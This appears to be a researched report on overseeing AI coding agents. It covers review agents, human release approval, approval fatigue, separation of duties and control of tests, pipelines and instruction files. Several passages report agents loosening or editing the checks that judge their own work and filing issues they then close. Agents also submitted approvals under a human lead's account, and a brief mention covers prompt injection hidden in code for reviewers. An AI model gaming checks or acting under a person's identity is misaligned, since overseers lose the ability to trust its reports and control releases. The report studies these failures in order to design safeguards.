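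Anthropic's own service costs $15–25 per review on average, five to eight times what Opus 5 cost in the benchmark. Yang and colleagues didn't test that service, but they ran Opus 5 in Claude Code with its review command. It started nine helper agents per run, and it cost much more and did worse than in GitHub's simpler harness.

### Shared blind spots

A reviewer is useful to the extent that it notices problems the writer missed. An agent that reviews another agent's code may miss the same problems, because it runs on the same model, relies on the same description or lacks the same information.

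Agents often review code written by the same product. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests that an AI product had reviewed. In 208,145 of them, the same product, such as Copilot, was both author and reviewer. This shows that few teams deliberately choose a different reviewer, but it doesn't prove that a model was checking its own work, because one product can run several different models.

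*Style, Not Self* (2026) suggests that when a model favours its own code, it is mostly responding to the code's style rather than to having written it. Claude Haiku preferred its own solutions to those of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, 75% of the time, while other models preferred Haiku's about 64% of the time. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers had normalised the style of the code.

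A misleading description is harder to deal with, since every reviewer receives the same one. In one CRBugBench task, taken from the browser-testing tool Selenium, the author explained in both the description and a code comment what a condition was supposed to do. The code did something else, and every model endorsed it. Suppose the refund agent writes that repeated requests are safe because the payment provider ignores duplicates. If that is false, five reviewers who believe it are no better than one. An attacker can also hide instructions to the reviewer in a comment or other text in the code, and Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence.

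Missing information has the same effect. A reviewer from any company can only guess at the shop's rule for partly shipped orders.

#### How far models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on test questions and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, according to Song. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so reviewers may not become more independent as models improve.

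Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned such correlations into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation *φ* between their errors, they are worth about

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Nine judges from seven families of models, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had an average correlation of 0.391. That makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more similar judges can't raise this number above 1 / 0.391, about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. The exact figures may not apply to code.

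*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports still higher error correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on forecasting questions. I give this little weight here because a forecast's error is its distance from the actual outcome, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have an error correlation of 1 without sharing any particular misconception.

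Two studies measured correlated faults in writing code, but not in reviewing it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same program. It ran 48 versions written by agents on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometrical error, whichever company's model or programming language they used.

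Taking the majority answer from three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the reduction came from outvoting a few very bad versions, one of which failed more than 10,000 times. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs because at least two of the versions had the same fault.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among programs from different models achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, while voting among programs from a single model achieved less than 30%.

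#### Does mixing providers help?

Song tested whether mixing models improves review, using 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 with 150 errors planted in them. Ten of the pieces were code and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. A fresh session of Opus 4.6 together with GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh sessions of Opus 4.6 found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 came close to the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the mixed pair may have beaten Opus 4.6 only because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer.

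The mixed pair also found fewer errors than it would have if the two reviewers' misses had been unrelated (85 instead of about 96). On code alone, the same-model reviewer had the best overall score, and a cheap model from another company did no better than the author's own model. Song's automatic matching of findings to errors was rough, so small differences in these scores mean little.

In CRBugBench, combining three different models gained 2.5 points, while combining three runs of one model gained 3.5. The mixed group did better if only the first finding in each review counts. But nothing here suggests that adding a second provider helps more than using a better model or a better prompt. Mixing models seems most useful when the second is at least as strong as the first. Giving the reviewer something the author didn't have, such as held-out tests or the customer's original request, should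 do more than mixing models to counter misleading descriptions, though none of these studies tried it.

### Routine and consequential changes

Yang and colleagues think the evidence supports leaving people out of review only for narrow changes with small consequences. Monperrus would also leave them out for bug fixes, as routine changes. The benchmark is evidence against that, since agents were markedly worse at reviewing bug fixes than new features, and a fix to the refund code can pay customers twice just as easily as the original code could. What the code does is a better guide to whether a person is needed than the type of change. The shop could let an agent approve a new sentence on the help page, or a small refactor of well-tested product search code, because a mistake there would do little harm and be easy to undo.

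Monperrus proposes that people step in when a change crosses a risk threshold or when the agent is uncertain. Only the threshold is dependable, because in the Selenium task every model approved the faulty condition, and a rule based on the agent's uncertainty would have let it through. Ordinary code should therefore select the changes that need human review, using a list of paths and capabilities that the agents can't edit.

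For payment code and migrations, the shop should use a review agent and still require a person's approval. For a few dollars, the agent identifies most of the bugs people miss, so it is worth using on any important change. It still misses too many bugs to replace a person's approval, particularly on private code. Anthropic has good reason to promote agent review, but its guidance still requires a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code, to approve the merge. A member of the Claude Code team told O'Reilly that, at least for now, Anthropic's engineers must also understand every line an agent creates.

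An organisation can test a review agent on its own repositories instead of relying on results from other people's. It can take a few dozen of its past bugs, have the agent review the changes that introduced them, and count how many of the bugs the agent identifies. It should also have the agent review changes that turned out to be sound. If the agent reports a serious fault in half of the sound changes, developers will soon learn to override it.

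## Human approval before release

Once the refund change has passed its tests and reviews, someone at the shop has to decide whether to release it to customers. The shop can release a spelling correction under a rule agreed in advance, but code that moves money needs a named person to approve it. People have limited time, though, and their attention fades when they approve many changes in a row.

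### What the approver decides

The approver decides whether the change does what the shop wanted. The head of payments can check this without reading any code by refunding one jumper from a partly shipped order in staging and seeing whether the amount is right. The approver must judge whether the evidence is good enough: whether the tests ran on this version, whether they covered duplicate requests, and whether anyone tried to refund someone else's order. The approver also has to decide whether the shop can accept the remaining risk, since a fault it could tolerate in a quiet week may be unacceptable in the week before Christmas. If refunds go wrong, the approver has to explain why the shop turned them on, and an agent can't take over that responsibility.

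An approver can do this without reading every line of code, but may need to read some, such as the few lines that stop total refunds from exceeding what the customer paid. Even an approver who reads all the code still needs to ask about partly shipped orders, because only the shop can decide how to handle them.

For *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) asked two engineers at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, when their reviews of agent-built changes had mattered. Both said it was when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or boundary values. One of them ran a test that had passed in the pipeline, and it failed three times out of five. The same engineer found little value in confirming what the pipeline already showed. Two people are a very small sample, and Manji manages both, but their answers are consistent with the limits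 of automatic checks.

Few published proposals would remove the human decision entirely. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) found 44 documents that took a position on the future of pull requests, and only one proposed abolishing both pull requests and human review. LLVM, a large compiler project, bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval. Even Monperrus, who would end mandatory human review, makes an exception for high-risk changes.

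### A healthcare platform whose operator could not read the code

Ferris and Bonilla studied a case in which the approver had to work without reading the code. She operated a healthcare practice's platform and had no formal training in software engineering. Coding agents built the platform, which supports note-taking, scheduling and payroll and handles access control, backups and audits. The researchers interviewed her in June and August 2026 and, where they could, checked her account against six months of project records.

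A change to the platform went through these steps:

1. The main coding agent reread the project's rulebook, its task lists and its saved instructions for recurring jobs, because each session started without memory of the last one.
2. The operator described the feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach.
3. The agent wrote the code and the project's tests ran.
4. A second agent, which had not seen the development conversation, reviewed the change.
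5. The operator tried the result in a private staging system.
6. If she approved it, the change went to production.

She could also order wider audits by fresh agents to look for problems the usual process had missed. For difficult decisions she consulted a "council" of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each answered the same brief without seeing the others' answers, and she weighed their recommendations. The agents that wrote and reviewed the code all used Claude models, so they may have missed the same problems.

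When the operator confirmed a fault, the agent fixed it, searched for similar faults elsewhere and, where appropriate, added a test. It could also propose a lesson for later sessions, which became permanent only if she approved it. The agents wrote the code and did most of the reviewing, but she decided what went into production. File permissions and the system's design prevented the agents from accessing production data.

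Controlling the rules was as important as approving releases, because a bad rule can affect every later session, unlike a bad line in an abandoned draft.

The operator had the agents deliberately recreate particular failures and checked that the tests caught them, which is a targeted form of mutation testing. To find gaps in her checks, Ferris and Bonilla compared them with four outside references that nobody had consulted while building them: two lists of common web security risks, a list of dangerous software weaknesses, and the US security rules for health data. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%. That is impressive for someone who could not have written the platform, but it doesn't measure how well the checks work. The references are also public, so the models may have learned them in training.

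#### Checks that gave false reassurance

Several backup monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so it would show 100% if 20 of 100 checks didn't run and the other 80 passed.

In the most serious incident, a monitor that could make repairs misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to fix it, which disrupted the platform.

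Staging worked well for things the operator could see, such as whether a page behaved as she intended. The clearest failures involved things she could learn only from software reports. A trained programmer would not have been much better able to check the backups, because reading a backup script doesn't show that last night's copy will restore.

Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from these incidents, and an approver can turn them into questions about any check:

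- Does it observe the intended outcome, or something that is easier to measure? The payment provider's acceptance of a refund request doesn't prove that the customer got the money.
- Is there evidence that it ran? The refund tests should leave a dated record for this version of the code.
- Do missing and empty results stay visible? A report should list 78 passes and 2 missing results, not a pass rate of 100%.
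- Is its authority limited enough that a wrong result can't cause immediate harm? A monitor that suspects double refunds might alert someone or pause new refunds, but it shouldn't start charging customers' cards to recover the money.

This is one operator's experience with one platform, and she helped create both the software and the process for governing it. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that this may have made her account too favourable. They do not claim that the process reduced defects or made the platform secure or legally compliant. Her reports of failure are more convincing than her reports of success, because she had little reason to exaggerate the failures. The case shows that someone who can't read code can still hold real authority over a release, but the quality of her decisions depended on checks that sometimes misled her.

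### How many changes one person can judge

The healthcare operator approved work on a single platform. A large software factory produces far more. In the one that Jiang and Lysenko studied, merges rose from about two a day to about 35 after the agents started, and peaked at 115. The time one person needs to approve them is

hours = changes × minutes per change / 60

At ten minutes each, 35 changes take nearly six hours to review, and 115 take about 19 hours. Ten minutes is only enough to read a summary, look over the test results and perhaps try one case in staging. An approver who can spare three hours a day has about five minutes for each of 35 changes, or 94 seconds for each of 115.

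Reading all the code would take far longer. Ferris and Bonilla cite a developer whose weekly output grew with coding agents from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000.

In Jiang and Lysenko's factory, a second person approved 534 of 541 merges. But one reviewer approved 502 changes without requesting any edits, so it is unclear how effective the approvals were as a check.

Adding approvers would spread the work, but each would know less about what the others had approved. Approval can also slow a team down. At Bashi AI, the median time from opening a change to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after the company began requiring approval from a second account. Other parts of the process changed in the same weeks, so Manji does not attribute the increase to approval alone.

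An organisation could require approval for each release instead of each merge. In Jiang and Lysenko's factory, two releases delivered the fixes for 94% of the resolved issues to users. Two decisions are manageable, but each would have covered hundreds of fixes, too many for an approver to weigh one by one. Approving releases works only if earlier checks have sorted the fixes and the approver can see which few deserve attention.

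### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of these actions are probably routine, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment.

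In one coding study, 1,053 paid testers worked without knowing which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier prompts.

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier judges each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers blocked only six that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

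Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing at stake, and people might check a command more carefully if it could affect their own production database. The experiment also doesn't show how often the classifier blocks safe commands. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that an organisation shouldn't count frequent permission prompts as a strong control.

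Users are much more critical of plans than of permission prompts, and reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A user can compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas a permission prompt usually concerns one command among dozens or hundreds. This suggests that release approvals should be infrequent and focus on the outcome. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic advises people to review the agent's actions themselves, even with auto mode on.

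The shop could test its own approvers in a similar way. A few times a year, it could submit a dummy release with an obvious fault, such as a failed refund test in the summary, and see whether anyone refuses it.

### What people understand of code they did not write

Even an attentive approver can fail to understand the software. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand a program that an agent wrote for them. Fifty-four computer science students built a browser game similar to noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards everyone answered questions about their own program without looking at it, and then added features without the agent.

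The agent's users finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they understood less of the result:

| Question about the student's own program | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent snippets is in it? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

On the snippet question, the agent's users scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they barely recognised their own code. Yet they did no worse than the chatbot group when adding features. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to the agent giving its users a better program to start from, which offset their weaker understanding of it.

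Some students sent another prompt without reviewing the last edits, which automatically accepted those edits. They averaged 62% on the questions, compared with 78% for students who accepted edits file by file. The second group had also scored higher on web programming beforehand, and each group had only six or seven people, so careful review may not explain the difference.

The participants were students working on one small website with GPT-4.1, now an old model, so professionals may do better. The near-equal scores on predicting changes are mildly reassuring for release decisions, because an approver mainly needs to know how the software behaves, but Balepur and colleagues warn that those questions may have been too easy. Recognising the code matters more after release, when somebody may have to find the line that is giving customers double refunds. The shop needs at least one person who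 understands its payment code well enough to do that, even if somebody else approves the release.

#### How experienced developers keep control

Experienced developers protect their understanding by supervising agents closely, according to *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025). The researchers watched 13 professionals work with agents and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. Nine of the 13 worked in areas they knew and carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three had unfamiliar tasks and didn't always read the code, but they closely monitored the agent's decisions and the running program. The last wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations.

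They also worked in small steps. Two of the developers had plans with more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. In the survey, 12 people described agents as unsuitable for replacing human expertise or decisions, and eight described them as unsuitable for high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work. Nobody described them as suitable for either. For deployment and pipeline work, eight people described agents as unsuitable and three as suitable.

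The paper's title is too sweeping. Vibe coding was common in the SWE-chat sessions, although those were not limited to professionals. Agents have also improved since 2025, and Huang, Reyna and colleagues accept that developers may now have less need to review every line. Their findings describe a good way for one developer to supervise one agent, but an organisation that merges 35 changes a day can't work through each one six steps at a time, so it has to decide which changes deserve that much care.

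### Approval by risk

Three properties of a change give a reasonable basis for that decision. Reversibility is how fully the shop could undo the change's effects. Data sensitivity covers the personal information and money that the change can touch. Reach is the number of customers, records or later releases that a fault could harm. The refund change contains parts that differ on all three:

| Part | Reversibility | Data sensitivity | Reach | Approver |
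|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the refund page | Minutes to undo | None | Visitors to one page | Automatic checks and a review agent |
| Payment code | Code is easy to restore, money isn't | Customers' money | Everyone who requests a refund | Head of payments |
| Database migration | Hard to undo once new records depend on it | All order records | Every customer with an order | Head of orders |
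| New pipeline step | Easy to remove, but the migrations it ran remain | None directly | Every later release | Owner of the pipeline |
| Turning refunds on | Easy to stop, except for money already sent | Customers' money | Every customer who gets the feature | Release manager |

A serious risk on any one property should be enough to require a named approver. If the shop scores each from 1 to 3, the risk tier is the highest score and not the average:

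tier = max(reversibility risk, data sensitivity, reach)

The pipeline step might score 2 for reversibility, 1 for data and 3 for reach. Its average is 2, but the 3 for reach puts it in tier 3. If the agent submits all the refund work as one change, the whole change takes the tier of its riskiest part.

Sorting saves time only if the top tier is small. In Jiang and Lysenko's factory, 77% of the agents' merges changed code that users install. If a person had to approve all of those, they would have 27 of the 35 daily changes to review, which would take four and a half hours at ten minutes each. If only seven need approval, the approver can spend half an hour on each and finish in three and a half hours. On a day with 115 changes, the same proportion would be 23, which would take eleven and a half hours. Some should wait until the next day, because otherwise the approver will spend less time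 on each.

#### When the sorting is wrong

A dangerous change sorted into a low tier never reaches the approver, so even a careful approver cannot catch it. If seven changes a day are consequential and the sorting rule identifies 90% of them, it misses an average of 0.7 a day, or 14 in twenty working days.

A rule that uses file paths to decide which changes need approval can miss payment code in an unexpected folder. A rule based on the agent's description can miss a change to when money moves if the agent calls it a "small refactor". Changes that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent might add a refund function, then a week later add a button that calls it. The first change looks harmless because nothing uses the function yet, and the second looks like a change to the page layout, so neither gets a named approver, even though together they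 let customers send themselves money.

The shop can reduce such mistakes by having ordinary code assign the tier from the edits themselves, including which functions the new code calls. That code should put anything it doesn't recognise in the top tier. A language model may raise a tier but shouldn't be able to lower one. With that limit, false alarms from an imprecise check like the one MuleSoft held back would waste some of the approver's time but wouldn't let anything dangerous through.

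A person should also read a random sample of the low-tier changes, because otherwise nobody will know how often the rule fails. If a sample of *n* changes contains no misclassified ones, the true rate of misclassification is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Sixty clean changes would suggest a rate below 5%, but with 28 low-tier changes a day, a rate of 5% would still mean 28 dangerous changes in the wrong tier every twenty working days.

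### Separation of duties when an agent is the author

Separation of duties means no one person can both make a change and put it into use. It protects against fraud as well as mistakes, because a dishonest employee would need an accomplice.

The shop takes card payments, so the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) may apply to its refund code. This version, 4.0.1, has been in force on its own since the PCI Security Standards Council retired the previous one at the end of 2024. Three of its requirements bear on who may approve the change:

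- Requirement 6.2.3: the organisation must review custom software for vulnerabilities before release and correct what it finds. The review may be manual, automated or both.
- Requirement 6.2.3.1: if the organisation reviews code manually, the reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know secure coding and review techniques. Management must also approve the change before release. A person with formal responsibility for release control counts as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code.
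- Requirement 6.5.4: the organisation must separate roles between production and earlier environments "such that only reviewed and approved changes are deployed".

The standard doesn't always require a person to read the code. A review agent could plausibly count as an automated process under 6.2.3, although an assessor may want evidence that it finds vulnerabilities. The guidance on manual review describes the work as tiring and recommends reviewing small amounts at a time, but a reviewer with 115 changes could not work that way.

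These requirements do not mention AI agents. If an agent counts as the "originating code author", the engineer who asked for the refund code could review it, because the engineer didn't write it. That would satisfy the wording of the manual-review rule but defeat its purpose. According to the standard's guidance on separating roles, hiding something should require two people to collude. An engineer who both directs the agent and approves its work could do it alone, even if a review agent under the same engineer's control also checks the code.

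The safer choice is to treat the engineer who directed the agent as the author. Under manual review, a second engineer would then review the refund code, and a release manager who neither directed the agent nor reviewed the code would approve it. The coding agent should not have credentials to release code to production. The standard allows small teams whose members hold several roles to use additional procedures that provide accountability. An assessor could read these passages differently, so the shop should agree on an interpretation with the assessor before relying on it.

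#### An approval that no person may have made

Separation of duties also fails if the records don't show whether a person or an agent acted. Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. Under the relevant criterion, a company should authorise, test and approve changes, but it doesn't need a second person to review them. Bashi AI chose to use such reviews as its evidence.

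Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main codebase, excluding a bot's routine dependency updates, had an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead. The agents had instructions to review changes and submit approvals this way, and GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by Manji. Manji made some of these decisions and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production.

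A condition written into an approval can also be missed. One engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that somebody fix a figure that readers could otherwise mistake for a valid one. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. A reviewer with a condition should request changes instead, which blocks the merge until the reviewer is satisfied.

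Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and letting only people hold the credentials for approving changes. On GitHub, an organisation can list only people as code owners and require approval from one of them. Agents can then comment on a change and submit approvals, but their approvals won't meet the requirement. Monperrus also wants review agents to have their own signed identities, but would let their approvals count. Manji had not tested the recommended arrangement, and three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using the lead's account.

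For refund software, the head of payments should approve the release from an account that no agent can use. The approval record should identify the exact version of the code, the evidence the head of payments relied on, and any remaining risk they accepted, such as a wrong refund that the shop could not recover.

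## Who may change the checks, the pipeline and the agents' instructions

The head of payments relies on test results to approve the refund release, so anyone who can change the tests can influence the approval. If the agent that wrote the refund code can also change the tests, a pass is weak evidence that the code works. The same goes for the pipeline file, which determines which tests run and when, and for the instruction files that agents read before starting work.

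An agent can weaken a gate through sensible maintenance. Suppose the refund change also moves a slow test to a nightly run. The 40-minute test buys a jumper in a copy of the shop, refunds it and checks the customer's balance. The agent accurately describes the edit as "speed up the pipeline", and it hasn't deleted any test. But a change that pays refunds twice can now merge at ten in the morning and stay in the shared code until the test fails at two the next morning. If the shop releases new code in the afternoon, the fault reaches customers before the test runs.

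The usual dashboard figures would improve even though more defective changes get through. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, the tests rejected 150 of the 200 defective ones. If the slow test was the only one that caught 20 of those, 870 changes now pass before merge instead of 850, and 70 of them are defective instead of 50. The dashboard would show a faster pipeline and a pass rate that has risen from 85% to 87%.

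A good pass rate doesn't show that agents' pipeline edits are safe, because loosening a check would also raise the pass rate. Ghaleb found that pipeline runs succeeded 75.6% of the time for agents' pull requests that changed pipeline files and 74.9% for the rest, and concluded that agents handle these files reliably. The edits may well have been sound, but these figures don't rule out loosened checks.

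A pull request that edits the pipeline can change the checks that run on it. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, call this a circular verification failure. They studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in two datasets of popular open-source projects. When agents changed application code and deployment files together, as in the refund change, 43.1% of the pull requests in one dataset and 56.2% in the other merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author, compared with 19.0% for similar changes by people. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting, and the agents were early ones. Still, a team can't assume that a change to the pipeline will attract extra attention. The team can avoid the circularity by running the checks defined in the main codebase instead of the pull request's version.

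### Two factories whose agents edited the checks

To study what happens when agents write many such changes, Jiang and Lysenko observed two software factories at one company, one for 15 days and the other for 17. The main one maintains a command-line tool that applies security patches to the outside libraries a program uses. About 30 agents run on a schedule, each with a standing objective such as finding bugs or speeding up the pipeline. On each run, an agent reads the issues and pull requests on GitHub, does one limited task and stops. No central program assigns the work.

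This is the factory whose merges rose to about 35 a day. On one sampled day its agents cost $1,200 for 69 merges, or about $17 each, excluding the cost of running the pipeline. Over the whole period, agents filed 95% of the 704 issues and people filed the rest. Merged changes closed 450 of the 704 as fixed.

At least 25 of those 450 fixes (5.6%) were wrong. Seventeen broke another case of the same problem, and eight left part of it unfixed. Nobody reopened any of the 25 issues, so a team that relied on reopened issues to find bad fixes would have missed them all. Twenty-two of the 25 were reported within a day of the merge, mostly by agents that hunt for bugs. Fourteen were corrected before release, but seven reached users uncorrected.

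Agents wrote 40 of the 58 pipeline changes there. Two language models classified seven of those 40 as loosening a check. Separately, agents sped up the pipeline by moving end-to-end tests to nightly runs, the same edit as in the refund example, so some breakages were found only after the merge.

People reviewed these pipeline changes, and the human maintainer made all 16 changes to the agents' instructions. Jiang and Lysenko conclude that edits to the factory's own controls "stayed governed". The edits did follow the procedure, but that is weaker evidence of careful judgement, because one reviewer in the same factory approved 502 changes without requesting an edit. Jiang and Lysenko found no evidence of intentional gaming, but they did not test whether the agents' pipeline changes caused any of the 25 bad fixes.

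The second factory maintains the software that validates security patches. Its agents work from a shared database, and one of them judges each fix before a person approves it. The agents produced 21 merged fixes at about $41 each, and people had to amend seven of them. When the researchers replayed 14 of the fixed problems, three recurred. The factory's operators stopped the agents on day 16.

#### How activity can pass for progress

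Jiang and Lysenko describe a factory with three quantities that change over time: the product *P*, the backlog of issues *B* and the checks *E*. Measured progress is what the checks report about the other two:

*R* = *E*(*P*, *B*)

The company wants *R* to rise because *P* got better. But agents can raise it in three other ways, and the paper proposes a safeguard against each:

- **Workload.** Agents file issues and then close them, so they can create the work they get credit for. People should therefore set the value of each kind of task in advance, for example by ranking a broken installation above a badly worded message.
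- **Evaluator.** Agents edit the checks that decide whether their work passes. Held-out tests should judge the work as well.
- **Delay.** A fix counts as soon as it merges, before anyone knows whether it will hold. The factory should count it only after a fixed wait, such as two weeks.

Together the safeguards form an independent evaluator that the agents can't alter. Of the main factory's 450 fixes, 425 reached users. Seven of those are known to be wrong, which leaves at most 418 correct fixes, since some faults may remain undiscovered. That count still includes any fixes to trivial issues, because nobody had assigned the issues values beforehand.

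This evaluator is still a proposal. Jiang and Lysenko plan to assign pull requests at random to the ordinary gate or to one with held-out tests. Detecting a halving of the 5.6% error rate would take more than 800 fixes in each group, or about three months. The current count of bad fixes also depends on how hard the factory's own agents look for them, so the known error rate would probably fall if the company cut back the bug hunters to save money.

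The study can't show that the agents alone caused the rise in merges, because the company introduced them over 11 days while changing their instructions. Both factories kept human approval, so the results don't show how much of it the factories needed. The results come from one company over a few weeks, but they show that agents will rewrite a large part of their own checks during ordinary work.

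### Instruction files as unmanaged software

Instruction files, with names such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, look like documentation, so the need to protect them is less obvious than it is for a pipeline file. They contain build commands, coding conventions and prohibitions in ordinary English, and the harness gives them to the model at the start of every session.

In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) argues that companies should manage agents' configuration files as they manage software. Madatha examined 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found that 10.1% of the tracked configuration files were exact duplicates of files in other, independent repositories. If the original file contains a mistake, correcting it won't correct the copies, and their owners may not know that an original exists.

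The 10.1% rate may be a poor guide to agents' instruction files. About four fifths of the tracked files were ordinary GitHub pipeline files, so the rate for instruction files alone could be much higher or lower. About 58% of the instruction files had only ever had one commit, although many were only a few months old. Fewer than 1% declared what the agent was permitted to do, but Madatha warns that the program that looked for these declarations was unreliable.

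#### Outdated instructions

An outdated instruction file can do harm. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instructions asked for one convention and the working code used another. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

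Xu and Wu's explanation is that developers train models to give instructions priority, and the harness presents the file as an instruction but the code as information returned by a tool. Adding one sentence that gave the existing code precedence over the documentation raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4% and stopped the rewrites. The sentence helps when the file is out of date. But if the shop had just decided to store money in pence and had updated its instructions before its code, the sentence would lead agents to follow the old code.

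Even an up-to-date rule in an instruction file can make an agent's work worse. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) found that one agent's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% when it applied a rule that clashed with the tasks.

Old rules also pile up. For *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Aliabadi (2026) recorded 118 agent failures over six weeks in a personal repository, then replayed five with and without the rule or check that had fixed them. With a current model, the agent finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those the failure didn't occur even without the fix. The failure in the fourth was an outdated count in the documentation, which only an automatic check prevented. The experiment was small, with three runs per condition, but it suggests that organisations could prune rules by removing one in a copy of the repository, repeating the task that led to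 it and seeing whether the failure returns. They would need far more than three repetitions before dropping a rule that guards against a rare disaster.

A rule is easier to remove if somebody wrote down why it exists, according to research summarised in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026). *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) recommends that each instruction file list its reviewers and the events that should prompt a review, such as a new build command or a change in the test procedure.

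### A control plane for agents' instructions

Madatha built a system, Rel(AI)Build, that puts instruction files through controls like those for outside libraries. If the shop used it, its instructions for payment agents would pass through these steps:

1. **Hash.** The approved instructions sit in a central registry with a hash. When a project installs them, the system computes the hash again and stops if the two differ.
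2. **Permission check.** Each agent belongs to one of five tiers, from read-only to coordinator. Installation fails if the instructions for a read-only agent request a shell.
3. **Lockfile.** The project keeps a list of what it installed and from where. The system stamps the list with a fingerprint that depends on a secret key, so an accidental edit makes the stamp invalid.
4. **Audit log.** Each installation or update adds a line that records the time, the user and the action.
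5. **Phase gates.** A feature moves through stages such as specification, design, implementation, testing and review. Ordinary code refuses to start a stage before the previous one has ended, or to close a stage in which agents wrote files until a security scan is clean. After three failed attempts at an automatic fix, the work goes to a person. People also approve the specification, the design, the finished work and the merge.

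The system also compares instructions with an earlier, reviewed version. If *A* is the set of different words in the old version and *B* the set in the new one, their similarity is

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The similarity score shows how much of the wording changed, which is a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. A score of 0.80 or more counts as low risk. Adding one new word to a file with 100 distinct words gives 100/101, or 0.99. Deleting "not" from the instruction "do not skip tests" would give a score of 1 if "not" appears elsewhere in the file. The hash would detect either edit.

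#### What the tests cover

Madatha tested the controls by deliberately breaking the rules. The system stopped all 10 installations of altered files, rejected all 15 agents that requested tools above their tier and blocked all 20 dangerous commands. These conformance tests show that each control does what its designer intended on cases built to trigger it. Madatha states that they do not show how well the system works in a company. Nobody has measured whether developers who use it release fewer faults, or how much the phase gates slow them down.

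Some of the protection is also weaker than it sounds. By default, the system derives the lockfile's key from the file's location, and any program running under the same user account, as a coding agent often does, can obtain the key and forge a valid stamp. The design allows for a company-wide signing key, but Madatha had not yet built that part. The audit log has a similar weakness, because the published procedure checks each line only against a hash of that line's own content. It would miss a deleted line, and anyone able to edit the log could calculate a new hash for a false line.

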